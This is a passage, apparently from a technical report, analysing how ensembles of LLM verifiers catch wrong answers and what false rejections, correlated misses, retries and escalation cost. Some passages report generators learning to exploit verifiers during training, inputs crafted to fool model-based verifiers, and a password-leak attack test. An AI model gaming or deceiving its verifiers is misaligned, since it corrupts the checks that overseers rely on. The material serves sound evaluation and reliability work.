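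The damage from a shared error also depends on how widely the generator can reuse it. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each. They held the number of accepted errors constant and varied how many problems shared an accepted wrong answer. Before training, accepted errors made up 12.8% of the answers that earned a reward. Training cut this share to 2.5% when every problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When one wrong answer worked on every problem, training raised the share to an average of 16.0%, and true accuracy was 84% instead of 97%.

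The model uses the same weights for every problem, so rewarding an answer on one problem makes the model more likely to give it on the others, and rejecting it makes the model less likely to. Individual runs varied widely around the averages. Of ten runs with the universal wrong answer, one ended at 56% accepted errors, but the median was 11%, slightly below the starting level. Whether such errors grew or shrank also depended on the size of the training steps. The comparison between widely and narrowly accepted errors was more reliable, holding at every setting except one at which training broke down.

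Li and colleagues also found that two verifier repairs that removed the same number of errors could lead to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. They tested single verifiers, but the same reasoning should apply to an ensemble used as a reward. A new member that rejects a few errors that work on many questions may be worth more than one that rejects a larger number of isolated mistakes, even if the latter scores better on J measured before training.

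Accuracy on a fixed set of answers also doesn't show how well a verifier resists manipulation. Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained a verifier that was more accurate than off-the-shelf models in ordinary tests but easier for a generator to exploit during training. Inputs built to deceive verifiers also fooled most of the model-based verifiers they tested.

More verdicts from the same ensemble can't reveal which accepted answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove this for a fixed verifier that never rejects correct answers. If two answer keys differ only on answers the verifier accepts, training produces the same record of questions, answers and verdicts under either key, so nobody can tell from that record which key is right. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct answers. An ensemble with a fixed rule acts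 as one verifier, so the argument covers the errors that all its members accept. A developer may still be able to make a good guess, for example by knowing from experience that answers in a certain style are usually wrong.

A few true labels can make a large difference. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the self-judging model the correct answer in 1% of its evaluations, accuracy declined only slightly instead of collapsing.

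A developer can also keep one verifier out of the reward and use it only to check answers before delivery. The generator then can't learn the weaknesses unique to that verifier, though it may still learn any that the other verifiers share. Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments suggest that the choice of verifier matters. When one reward model picked the answers it scored highest, models from the same pretraining run also overrated them, while models from other runs scored them significantly lower.

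## What the any-dissent rule does to correct answers

Under the any-dissent rule, every added verifier is another chance to reject a correct answer. If each verifier rejects a share f of correct answers, independently of the others, m verifiers together reject 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ of them. If f is 5%, four verifiers together reject 18.5% of correct answers.

The table applies an f of 5% to the running example of 1,000 queries, 100 wrong answers and independent verifiers with a β of 0.40. The last column gives the error rate on rejected correct answers at which the expensive model would spoil as many answers as it repairs, assuming that it repairs two-thirds of the wrong answers it receives.

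| Verifier added | Wrong answers it newly rejects | Correct answers it newly rejects | Break-even error rate of the expensive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 45 | 89% |
| Second | 24 | 43 | 37% |
| Third | 9.6 | 41 | 16% |
| Fourth | 3.8 | 39 | 6.6% |

The number of wrong answers left to catch falls quickly with each verifier, while the number of correct answers hardly falls, so the fourth verifier rejects ten correct answers for every wrong one. Adding it reduces the errors that reach users only if the expensive model fails on fewer than 6.6% of the questions that the cheap model had already got right. If all the verifiers miss the same 10 errors, that limit drops to 3.8%. A good expensive model may well fail less often than that, but an operator should check before adding a fourth verifier.

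Measured values of f are often above 5%. The eight LLM judges in the data that Iyengar analysed rejected 6.9% of correct MATH-500 answers on average. For the LLM verifier mentioned earlier with 16.2% false negatives, f was at least 24%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports the 16.2% as a share of all 500 answers, of which at most 332 can have been correct.

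A strong verifier can also be too strict. On hard MATH problems, Rajput and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-4.1 accepted about 5% of a 7B generator's wrong answers, but it rejected 46% of all answers when 39% were wrong. These figures imply that, of every 100 answers, it rejected about 9 of the 61 correct ones, so f, the share of correct answers rejected, was roughly 15%. The interval on the 46% runs from 39% to 53%, so f could be between a few percent and a quarter.

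### Requiring more than one dissent

An operator can protect correct answers by rejecting only when two or more verifiers object. With four independent verifiers, the same β of 0.40 and the same f of 5%, the results are:

| Rule | Correct answers rejected, of 900 | Wrong answers delivered, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 45 (5%) | 40 |
| Four verifiers, one dissent rejects | 167 (18.5%) | 2.6 |
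| Four verifiers, two dissents reject | 13 (1.4%) | 18 |
| Four verifiers, three dissents reject | 0.4 (0.05%) | 52 |
| Four verifiers, four dissents reject | almost none | 87 |

Requiring two dissents rejects fewer correct answers and delivers fewer wrong ones than a single verifier. It also compares well with two verifiers under the any-dissent rule, which would reject 88 correct answers and deliver 16 wrong ones, but it takes twice as many calls. Requiring three dissents lets through more errors than one verifier alone, so the useful choice is between one dissent and two. Requiring one instead of two stops about 15 more wrong answers and rejects about 154 more correct ones.

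Jain and colleagues tried a threshold of this kind, rejecting feedback when at least 4 of 14 judges called it invalid. This veto caught more invalid feedback than a majority vote and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. But the improvement is modest, because 69% of the invalid feedback passed. Since most of the feedback was valid, the veto would reject about 42 valid items and 23 invalid ones per 1,000.

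Jain and colleagues chose the threshold to estimate how often each generator is right overall, not to screen individual answers. The veto's largest error in that estimate was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for majority voting. They needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold. An operator who wants to screen individual answers would need labels too, and might choose a different threshold.

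### When verifiers reject the same correct answers

The 18.5% figure assumes that the verifiers reject correct answers independently. If all four reject the same 5%, the ensemble rejects only 5%. In an intermediate case, every verifier rejects the same 3% of correct answers, and each independently rejects about 2% of the rest. Each verifier still has an f of 5%, but the ensemble rejects 10.8% of correct answers.

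Overlap of this kind makes the any-dissent rule reject fewer correct answers than it would if the verifiers erred independently, but it makes a two-dissent rule reject more. Requiring two dissents would reject 3.2% of correct answers in this case, more than twice the 1.4% expected under independence, because all four verifiers object to the shared 3%.

The veto data suggest that real judges tend to reject the same valid feedback. If each of the 14 judges independently rejected about 5% of valid feedback, four or more would reject the same item only about 0.4% of the time, but the measured figure was 4.5%.

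Verifiers often reject correct answers because of their form. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct. Most of these differed from the answer key in language, format or notation. In an example from the noisy-rewards study, a model answered 0.028672 and the key had the equivalent fraction, 448/15625. A program that compares text will reject that answer every time.

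Different programs can reject different formats, though. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested answer-checking programs on rewritten forms of correct answers, and two configurations of one software library gave different verdicts on 49.9% of them. Under the any-dissent rule, that pair would reject at least 49.9% of these correct answers. The rewrites were deliberately awkward, so the rate for ordinary answers should be much lower. Still, verifiers chosen because they miss different errors may also reject different correct answers.

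Rajput and colleagues designed their simulation so that the verifiers' false rejections overlap. They did not report how many answers the ensemble escalated, but their design implies how fast the number grows with each added verifier. If the verifiers share one classifier, as in the earlier reconstruction, the ensemble escalates an answer only when the classifier's output differs from it and at least one verifier is not blind to the input. The share of answers that m verifiers escalate is therefore proportional to 1 − ρᵐ. With ρ at 0.7, this factor is 0.30 for one verifier and 0.76 for four, so four verifiers escalate about 2.5 times as often as one. The ratio would be higher if each verifier had its own classifier.

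Another published figure limits how many correct answers the single verifier could have rejected. In the run without retraining, the researchers passed the delivered answers through that verifier again, and it rejected 4.8% of them. These must have been the teacher's answers, since the verifier would accept everything it had accepted before. The teacher is always right, so the classifier was wrong on those inputs. One verifier therefore rejected at most 4.8 correct answers per 100 queries, along with about 10 wrong ones. Scaling both by 2.5 gives 26 to 38 escalations per 100 queries for four verifiers, compared with 10 to 15 for one.

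### When another check makes accepted answers less reliable

So far, adding a verifier has always raised the share of accepted answers that are correct. Han shows that this can reverse. Han's two-sided theory gives each correct answer its own probability of being accepted, just as the earlier theory did for each wrong answer. Let A be the share of correct answers that all m verifiers accept. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are then

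(1 − q)/q × A/J

Both A and J fall as verifiers are added, and reliability improves only while J falls proportionally faster. Another verifier therefore helps only if it accepts a larger share of the surviving correct answers than of the surviving wrong ones.

In Han's example, half of the generator's answers are correct. A single verifier accepts 67% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The probability of accepting a wrong answer follows the same Beta distribution as before, and the probability of accepting a correct one follows a Beta distribution with shape parameters 8 and 4. The last column is calculated from the distribution for correct answers.

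| Verifiers (m) | Accepted answers that are correct, if independent | Accepted answers that are correct, Han's model | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 67% |
| 2 | 83.2% | 75.1% | 46% |
| 3 | 91.7% | 77.6% | 33% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 78.7% | 18% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 75.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 62.3% | 1.0% |

The peak comes at five verifiers because the fifth slightly raises the share of surviving answers that are correct and the sixth lowers it. The fifth accepts 75.0% of the surviving correct answers and 74.3% of the surviving wrong ones, while the sixth accepts 76.5% of the correct ones and 77.8% of the wrong ones. By then, the remaining wrong answers are very persuasive, and few of the correct answers are so clear that a verifier would almost never reject them.

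Han proves that long-run reliability depends on whether the correct or the wrong answers include more that nearly every call would accept. If the correct answers do, reliability keeps rising towards 100%. If the wrong answers do, it eventually falls towards zero, even though each verifier is better than chance when tested alone. If neither group has more, reliability levels off.

The example depends on a verifier that rejects many correct answers. With f at 33%, five checks reject 82% of the correct answers, so an operator would probably have stopped sooner. If f were 5%, the false rejections were independent, and the distribution of wrong answers stayed the same, reliability would not peak until the 31st verifier.

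When no verifier catches certain errors, the share of accepted answers that are correct peaks after far fewer verifiers. In the running example with 10 shared misses, the first four verifiers remove nearly all the errors that can be caught. The sixth accepts 97.6% of the surviving wrong answers but, at an f of 5%, only 95% of the surviving correct ones. This slightly lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct, though it still rounds to 98.5%. The larger problem is waste, because the sixth verifier sends another 35 correct answers per 1,000 queries to the expensive model.

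### Escalate, abstain or generate again

The harm from a false rejection depends on what the system does next. If it escalates to the expensive model, the user usually still gets a correct answer, at that model's price. If it abstains, the user gets no answer. If it generates and checks a new answer, the user may get a correct one on the second or third attempt.

Iyengar's results for software agents show how many correct answers abstention can lose. The agent tried to fix real bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and an LLM verifier judged each fix. With one attempt per bug, the agent resolved 32.5% of them. When the system submitted only fixes that the verifier rated at least 50% likely to be right, it resolved 25.1%, so the filter discarded nearly a quarter of the correct fixes. These rates don't reflect the benefit of withholding wrong fixes, which may be large for whoever maintains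 the software. With more attempts per bug, filtering became worthwhile, and the best threshold grew stricter.

Generating another answer after a rejection seems the easiest remedy. Han argues that under this scheme rejected correct answers "cost throughput, not precision", meaning that they use up attempts but don't make the returned answers less accurate. Calculating the error rate of the returned answers can test this claim.

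Suppose every attempt is wrong with probability q. An attempt ends the process with a wrong answer with probability qJ and with a correct one with probability (1 − q)A. Otherwise the system tries again under the same odds. Over unlimited attempts, the probability of returning a wrong answer is

qJ / (qJ + (1 − q)A)

False rejections raise the error rate because A is in the denominator. Each one leads to another attempt, which gives a wrong answer another chance to get through. With four independent verifiers in the running example, 0.35% of returned answers are wrong when f is 5%, compared with 0.28% when f is zero. In Han's example with five checks, the figures are 21.3% and 4.7%. Han's remark holds only if no wrong answer can pass, as the two-sided formula in the same paper implies.

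The assumption that every question is equally hard matters more here than false rejections do. The next table keeps the overall base error rate at 10% but varies how the errors are spread across questions.

| How the generator's errors are spread | Returned answers that are wrong, one verifier | Returned answers that are wrong, four verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| It fails on every question 10% of the time | 4.5% | 0.35% |
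| It fails half the time on 20% of questions and never on the rest | 5.9% | 0.61% |
| It always fails on 10% of questions and never on the rest | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, verification achieves nothing because the generator keeps producing wrong answers to the questions it cannot solve until one passes, which takes 39 attempts on average with four verifiers. If the system escalated at the first rejection, only 0.26% of queries would end with an accepted wrong answer. Stopping after ten attempts would help, but a wrong answer would still pass on 23% of the unsolvable questions with four verifiers and on 99% with one.

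Real generators are somewhere between these rows. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average but almost never solves 44 of the 128 tested. Lu and colleagues base their verifier gain on the claim that accuracy under unlimited retries converges to the share of accepted answers that are correct. This is exact only when questions are equally hard. If difficulty varies and the verifier's error rates are constant, their figure is an upper limit. They tested it with up to ten attempts, and it predicted well which pairs of generator and verifier would gain most, but it could do so without accurately predicting the size of the gain.

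In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary unit tests, then used a much larger set of tests to decide whether that program was correct. Retrying cannot make a passing program more likely to be correct, so accuracy has a ceiling however many attempts are allowed. For several weaker models, that ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy in a single attempt.

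Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a value of 1 to each correct program and a penalty to each wrong program that passed. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing was free. The models solved the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so later attempts went to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

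They found that wrong programs made up a larger share of the passing programs from weaker models. This is consistent with the earlier finding that β rises with the strength of the generator, because β is measured as a share of wrong programs rather than of passing programs. Iyengar, using the same kind of tests, found that about 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B passed, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. But GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs, so they can still be a smaller share of what passes.

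The unit tests in this study never rejected a correct program. Stroebl and colleagues considered false rejections a lesser problem, since the system can keep generating answers until a correct one passes. They noted that this approach would fail if a verifier rejected every correct solution to a task, but were unsure whether that happens in practice.

Some verifier programs written by LLMs reject every solution to their task, right or wrong. In *VerifierBench*, such programs produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a human audit of one benchmark's verifiers that found 28 defects, 24 of which caused false rejections. Some verifiers had pass marks that no solution could reach. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model under test.

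Under the any-dissent rule, if even one verifier rejects every answer to a question, including correct ones, retrying cannot help. A system that retries therefore needs a limit on attempts and a way to escalate the question once it reaches that limit. Repeated rejections can mean either that the generator cannot solve the problem or that a verifier is broken, and escalation handles both cases.

### Choosing the number of checkers and the threshold

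With retries, the operator has to balance the numbers of verifiers, required approvals and attempts. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol give a method for choosing the first two. Their system generates an answer, has n copies of one LLM check it, and starts again unless at least k of them approve. Setting k equal to n gives the any-dissent rule.

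The operator collects a sample of answers, labels them and has the checker judge each one many times. Watts and Sokol offer two ways to predict the failure rate, meaning the share of returned answers that are bad. The simpler one uses only the average approval rates for good and bad answers. The other keeps a separate approval rate for each sampled answer, so it allows for bad answers that are unusually convincing. The operator then calculates the failure rate and cost for every combination of n and k and discards any combination that another beats on both.

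The researchers tried this on two tasks. In one, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem and then faced a scripted objection that pressed it towards a wrong answer. It answered wrongly 62 times out of 100. In the other, a customer-service bot built on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret from an attacker, and it leaked the password 11 times out of 50. The researchers then ran the full system with six checkers until it had returned 1,000 answers for each task.

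| Task | Answers generated | Predicted from average approval rates | Predicted from separate approval rates | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics under pressure | 2,405 | 15.5% | 17.2% | 15.6% |
| Keeping a password secret | 1,137 | 2.2% | 4.2% | 3.2% |

Both predictions were close. Watts and Sokol give the threshold as four approvals, but with that threshold their formula predicts failure rates of only 3.7% and 0.4%. With a threshold of three, it gives the 15.5% and 2.2% they report, so the tests probably accepted any answer with at least three approvals.

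We can use the same formula to estimate the effect of a stricter threshold on the mathematics task, but the estimates are optimistic because they use average approval rates.

| Approvals required, of six | Returned answers that are wrong | Attempts per returned answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.5% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3.7% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 5.4 |
| 6 (any-dissent) | 0.08% | 17.5 |

The any-dissent rule returns the fewest errors but needs 17.5 attempts per answer, because only 15% of correct answers get approval from all six checkers. Requiring five approvals may be better unless errors are very harmful.

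Watts and Sokol extrapolate further, to a failure rate of one in a trillion at about 50 or 109 times the cost of an unchecked answer, depending on the prediction method. This requires at least one good answer to have a higher approval rate than every bad one. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this condition, and their samples are far too small to support it. Suppose the checkers always approve a certain kind of leaked password, and a tenth of the leaks are of that kind. A sample of 11 leaks would have a 31% chance of containing none of these. No number of checkers could then bring the failure rate below 2.7%, and the measured rate of 3.2% doesn't rule this out.

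## The cost of a query and the value of each extra verifier

An extra verifier costs more than its own calls. Each answer it newly rejects goes to the expensive model, which charges for the work and sometimes gets the question wrong. With m verifiers, the average query costs

G + mV + EH + DL + the cost of delay

G is the price of generating the answer, V the price of one verifier call, H the price of one escalation, and L the loss when a wrong answer reaches a user. E is the share of queries that the system escalates, q(1 − J) + (1 − q)(1 − A), where A is again the share of correct answers that all m verifiers accept. D is the share of queries for which the user receives a wrong answer. It is the sum of the residual error, qJ, and the share of queries that are escalated and that the expensive model gets wrong. Rajput and colleagues split delivered error into the same two parts, although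 the second is zero in their simulation.

L is the hardest of these to estimate. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) define the price of error as the amount an operator would pay to avoid one mistake. They suggest about $1 for search in an online shop and over $100 for medical note-taking. For medical diagnosis, they derive $333 from American malpractice data. They assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, that one in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, and that two-thirds of lawsuits involve a real error. One error in 1,500 then ends in a lawsuit, at $500,000 each. This covers only what the doctor's side pays out and omits harm to patients who never sue, so the full loss is larger.

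Some measures of cost leave L out. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) divides spending by the number of correct solutions and finds that common ways of spending more computation on each answer usually raise the cost per correct solution. On that measure a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, so it can't show whether a verifier is worth buying.

V depends on how much the verifier has to read and write. In *HALLMARK*, checking one citation with a single LLM call cost cents, while checking it with a local program cost a fraction of a cent. Verifiers that could use tools cost two to five times as much as a single call, without proportional gains. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a yes-or-no check by GPT-6 Astra used 87% as many tokens as the same model used to solve the problem. The problems were steps of modular arithmetic, where checking a result probably means recomputing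 it, so the ratio may be lower for answers that are easier to check than to produce.

A ratio that high can wipe out the saving from a cascade. Rajput and colleagues say that gpt-4.1's 46% rejection rate on hard MATH problems means paying the frontier price on nearly half of all traffic. But the verifier also has to read every answer, including the ones it accepts. If each check costs 0.87 of a strong-model answer and the same model handles the escalations, the total is 0.87 + 0.46, or 1.33 answers per query, which is more than having the strong model answer everything. The 0.87 comes from a different model and task, so 1.33 is only an illustration. At a 46% rejection rate, a check has to cost less than 54% of a strong-model answer for the cascade to save anything.

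### Parallel calls and early stopping

Under the any-dissent rule one rejection settles the matter, so an operator can call the verifiers one at a time and stop at the first rejection. The same answers reach users either way. If S₁ is the share of answers that the first verifier accepts, S₂ the share that the first two both accept, and so on, the expected number of calls is

1 + S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₘ₋₁

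because each verifier sees only the answers that all the earlier ones accepted. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) uses this sum for agents whose work a verifier checks in stages and halts at the first rejection. For an ensemble, each S is qJ + (1 − q)A for that number of verifiers. When most answers are correct and most correct answers pass, every S is close to 1 and the saving is small. The first three rows below use independent verifiers with a β of 0.40, and the last uses the reconstructed J from the simulation.

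| Case | Expected calls, of four | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of answers wrong, f of 2% | 3.84 | 4% |
| 10% wrong, no false rejections | 3.76 | 6% |
| 10% wrong, f of 5% | 3.50 | 12% |
| The simulation (43.8% wrong), no false rejections | 3.49 | 13% |

If verifiers never reject correct answers, the saving is at most q(m − 1)/m, which is 7.5% for four verifiers and a base error rate of 10%. The simulation saves little even though nearly half its answers are wrong, because each verifier accepts most of the wrong ones. In the third row, about half of the saving comes from correct answers that a verifier rejects early, and each of those answers has to be escalated.

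Early stopping also takes longer because the verifiers run one after another, and an answer that passes has to wait for all of them. Parallel calls take only as long as the slowest verifier. Zellinger and Thomson put the cost of waiting at about $1 a minute for medical note-taking, or 1.7 cents a second. If each call lasts one second, stopping early in the third row saves half a call on average but adds 2.5 seconds, which cost about 4 cents. It therefore saves money only if a call costs more than about 8 cents. When nobody is waiting, as in an overnight batch, early stopping saves money at any price per call.

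Early stopping matters more when verifiers differ in price. With two verifiers, the one with the lower ratio of price to rejection rate should run first. A test suite that costs almost nothing should run before a model call, and a human reviewer should come last. The order doesn't affect which answers pass.

Operators of long tasks can also reduce costs by checking less often. Zhao and colleagues ran 16-step chains of arithmetic, checked them with a program that never erred, and went back to the last checkpoint whenever a check failed. With a perfect checker, the best interval between checks grows roughly as the square root of the ratio of the cost of a check to the error rate per step. At an error rate of about 5%, the lowest-cost interval of those they tried was 4 steps when a check cost as much as one model call, 8 steps when it cost four times as much, and 16 steps when it cost sixteen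 times as much, as they had predicted. With fallible verifiers, errors are also harder to find in longer segments.

If the system generates a new answer after each rejection instead of escalating, the discarded attempts also cost money. Zhao and colleagues prove that when every attempt pays for all m checks, the cost per returned answer is (G + mV) divided by the share of attempts that pass. With V at 0.874 of a generation, 10% wrong answers and an f of 5%, a returned answer costs as much as 2.1 generations with one verifier and 6.1 with four, of which discarded attempts account for 1.6. The formula assumes that every attempt fails at the same rate, but in their data error rates varied sharply between steps.

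### What the next verifier adds

An operator should add a verifier as long as it prevents more loss than it costs. If verifiers differ in price or quality, the next dollar should go to the one that currently prevents the most loss per dollar. Aksu shows that when a budget is spent this way, the last dollar spent on each verifier in use prevents the same amount of loss, which is the standard condition for an optimum under a spending limit.

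For the simulation, the reconstructed formula for J gives the return directly. Going from m to m + 1 verifiers removes

q(1 − a)(1 − ρ)ρᵐ

of residual error. Only the last factor changes with m, so at a ρ of 0.7 each call buys 0.7 times what the previous one bought. The residual agreement, a, makes every verifier less useful by the same proportion but doesn't change how fast the returns shrink.

The inverse of this expression is the number of verifier calls needed to prevent one error. A verifier is worth adding if a delivered error costs more than that many calls. With q at 0.438 and a at 0.213, the threshold is about 14 calls for the second verifier, about 20 for the third and about 28 for the fourth. At a base error rate of 2%, it is about 300 calls for the second and about 620 for the fourth. Each threshold is 1.43 times the one before, so a tenfold rise in the cost of an error justifies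 six or seven more verifiers.

These thresholds are illustrative because ρ and a describe an artificial task. They also exclude retraining, which raises the average for the three extra verifiers from about 19 calls per error prevented to the 27 given earlier.

Escalations raise all the thresholds. Suppose one escalation costs as much as 25 verifier calls, which matches the gap between the largest and smallest models on the hypothetical price list at the start. Each wrong answer that a new verifier catches then costs 25 more calls, and the correct answers it rejects add further escalations. In the simulation there were at most 0.46 of these false rejections for each wrong answer caught, so the escalation columns give upper limits. In the reconstructed design, this ratio is the same for every added verifier. The last column also assumes that the false rejection rate stays the same when the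 base error rate falls.

| Verifier added | 43.8% wrong, calls only | 43.8% wrong, with escalations | 2% wrong, calls only | 2% wrong, with escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 14 | up to 50 | 300 | up to 770 |
| Third | 20 | up to 56 | 430 | up to 900 |
| Fourth | 28 | up to 65 | 620 | up to 1,090 |

At a base error rate of 2%, a new verifier could reject as many as 18 correct answers for every wrong one, and escalating those correct answers could cost more than the second verifier's own calls. *HALLMARK* reaches a similar conclusion about invented citations: checking with an LLM is worthwhile only in a narrow range of settings, where fakes are common or a human reviewer later filters out the false alarms.

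### The best number of checks grows slowly or fast

Han considers how many checks an operator should buy when a correct answer is worth U and each check costs c. If the verifiers are independent, the best number of checks grows with the logarithm of U/c. If the chance of fooling a verifier varies between wrong answers according to the Beta distribution described earlier, the best number grows as (U/c)^(1/(w + 1)), where w is the distribution's second shape parameter.

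In Han's worked case, β and the verdict correlation are both 0.3, and half of the generator's answers are wrong. This gives an exponent of 0.38, so a tenfold rise in U/c multiplies the best number of checks by about 2.4. If the verdicts were independent, the same rise would add about two checks. The numbers below come from comparing the gain from each extra check with its cost.

| U/c | Best number if independent | Best number with correlation 0.3 |
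|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 37 |

Correlated checks each remove fewer errors than independent ones, which can be a reason to buy more of them. Eight independent checks leave almost no errors for a ninth to remove. Many more errors remain after eight correlated checks, so a ninth is worth buying if those errors are expensive enough.

The figure of 37 shouldn't be taken literally, because Han's calculation leaves out false rejections. With a false rejection rate f of 5% and independent verdicts, 37 checks would reject 85% of correct answers. The power law also depends on some errors being very hard, but not impossible, to catch. The simulation's model has no such errors, so the best number of verifiers grows with the logarithm of the loss, as it does with independent verifiers.

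J can't fall below the residual agreement, a, so some reliability targets can't be met however much an operator spends on more verifiers of the same kind. In the running example with 10 shared misses, at most 98.9% of accepted answers can be correct, which rules out a 99% target. To reach 99.9%, a would have to be below 0.9%. In the simulation, at most about 86% of accepted answers can be correct.

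The marginal rule does not reveal this, because it only compares the next verifier's cost with the errors that verifier would remove. An operator can follow the rule correctly, stop at the right number of verifiers and still miss the target. Raising L changes the stopping point but not a.

### A priced example

On September 27, 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest flagship model, and $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Pricing* page of November 13, 2026 lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at the same $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens.

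Suppose Luna answers a 1,000-token question in 500 tokens, which costs $0.00035. Each verifier call reads 2,000 tokens (the question, the answer and the verifier's instructions) and writes 200, which costs $0.0003 at Haiku's per-token prices. Astra answers each escalated question, also in 500 tokens, for $0.035. One escalation costs as much as 117 verifier calls, compared with the 25 assumed above.

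The error rates come from the running example, in which 10% of answers are wrong, β is 0.40 and f is 5%. Astra repairs two-thirds of the wrong answers it receives and spoils 2% of the correct ones. The token counts and error rates are invented, and only the prices are real. The break-even columns give the smallest loss per delivered error at which the last verifier in each row pays for itself.

| Verifiers | Model charges per 1,000 queries | Wrong answers reaching users per 1,000 | Break-even loss, independent misses | Break-even loss, 10 shared misses |
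|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.35 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | $4.33 | 60.9 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| 2 | $6.96 | 45.8 | $0.17 | $0.20 |
| 3 | $9.02 | 40.2 | $0.37 | $0.54 |
| 4 | $10.80 | 38.4 | $1.00 | $2.43 |
| 5 | $12.44 | 38.1 | $5.63 | never pays |

The charges and the counts of wrong answers assume that the verifiers miss errors independently. The second verifier's calls cost $0.30 per 1,000 queries, and the escalations it causes cost $2.34. An operator who counted only the calls and assumed that Astra never errs would put the verifier's break-even point at about 1 cent instead of 17 cents. For this system, reducing false rejections would save more than finding a cheaper verifier. With four verifiers, Astra makes most of the remaining errors. Of the 38.4 wrong answers, about 32 are to questions that both Luna and Astra get wrong, and about 3 are cases where Astra replaced a correct answer with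 a wrong one.

Stronger verifiers cost more but should have lower error rates. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each cost $2 and $10 per million tokens, 20 times as much as the small models. At the small models' error rates, the break-even loss would rise to $0.55 for the second verifier, $1.39 for the third and $4.19 for the fourth. In this example, a lower f would help because the system would escalate fewer correct answers and Astra would spoil fewer of them.

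OpenAI and Anthropic charge the same at both of these levels, so a second verifier from the other developer costs no more than a second call to the first. Long prompts are an exception because Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price when Haiku rereads recently stored text (prompt caching). Rereading a 50,000-token contract costs $0.0005 instead of $0.005, and another developer's model can't use the stored copy. The discount therefore applies to repeated calls to one model, which share the most blind spots. But the difference is less than half a cent per query, a small price for a verifier that catches different errors.

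At Zellinger and Thomson's price of $1 per error for shop search, the first three verifiers pay for themselves, and the fourth breaks even only if the misses are independent. At $100 per error, as in medical note-taking, the first four pay for themselves easily, and so does a fifth if the misses are independent. A sixth would not pay for itself at any price per error, because it would add more errors than it removed. Per 1,000 queries, it would catch about 0.6 more wrong answers, of which Astra would repair 0.4, but it would also send Astra another 35 correct answers, of which Astra would spoil 0.7. With 10 shared misses, even the fifth verifier adds more errors than it removes.

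## Other ways to spend the same money

An operator who can afford three more verifier calls per query could instead pay for one call to a stronger verifier, have a sample of answers checked against the truth, find a better rule for combining verdicts, or make extra calls only on some queries. Researchers have tried all four but have rarely compared them directly with the any-dissent rule.

### One stronger verifier

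Rajput and colleagues kept the generator fixed (Qwen2.5-7B) and changed the verifier on 200 problems from the two hardest levels of the MATH benchmark. The small model gpt-4o-mini accepted 42% of the generator's wrong answers (95% interval 32% to 53%), while gpt-4.1 accepted 5% (2% to 12%) and gpt-5-mini accepted 9% (4% to 17%). With only about 78 wrong answers, the difference between gpt-4.1 and gpt-5-mini is too small to mean much.

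Three independent verifiers as good as gpt-4o-mini would together accept about 7% of wrong answers and four would accept 3%, so matching one strong call takes three or four weak ones. If the weak verifiers all accept the same 10% of errors, no number of them can match the strong call.

The researchers object that gpt-4.1's 46% escalation rate cancels a cascade's savings, but the cost is high mainly because the generator gets 39% of answers wrong. About 37 of the 46 escalations per 100 queries were wrong answers, which any equally effective method would also have to escalate. gpt-4o-mini looks cheaper partly because it lets through 16 of the 39 errors.

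The earlier priced example allows a rough comparison. Its small verifiers have a β of 0.40, close to the measured 0.42, and a stronger model costs 20 times as much per token. The comparison assumes that the strong verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, as gpt-4.1 did, and rejects either 15% of correct answers, roughly as gpt-4.1 did, or 5%, as the small verifiers do.

| Checks on each answer | Model charges per 1,000 queries | Wrong answers reaching users per 1,000 |
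|---|---|---|
| Four small verifiers, independent misses | $10.80 | 38.4 |
| Four small verifiers, 10 shared misses | $10.50 | 44.1 |
| One strong verifier, f of 15% | $14.40 | 39.4 |
| One strong verifier, f of 5% | $11.25 | 37.6 |

If the small verifiers miss errors independently, four of them cost less and leave fewer errors than the stricter strong verifier. If they share 10 misses, the strong verifier prevents about 5 more errors for $3.90, or $0.83 each. With an f of 5%, each extra error prevented costs about $0.12. An operator choosing between the two therefore needs to know how much the small verifiers' misses overlap and how many correct answers the strong one rejects, both of which matter more than the price per call.

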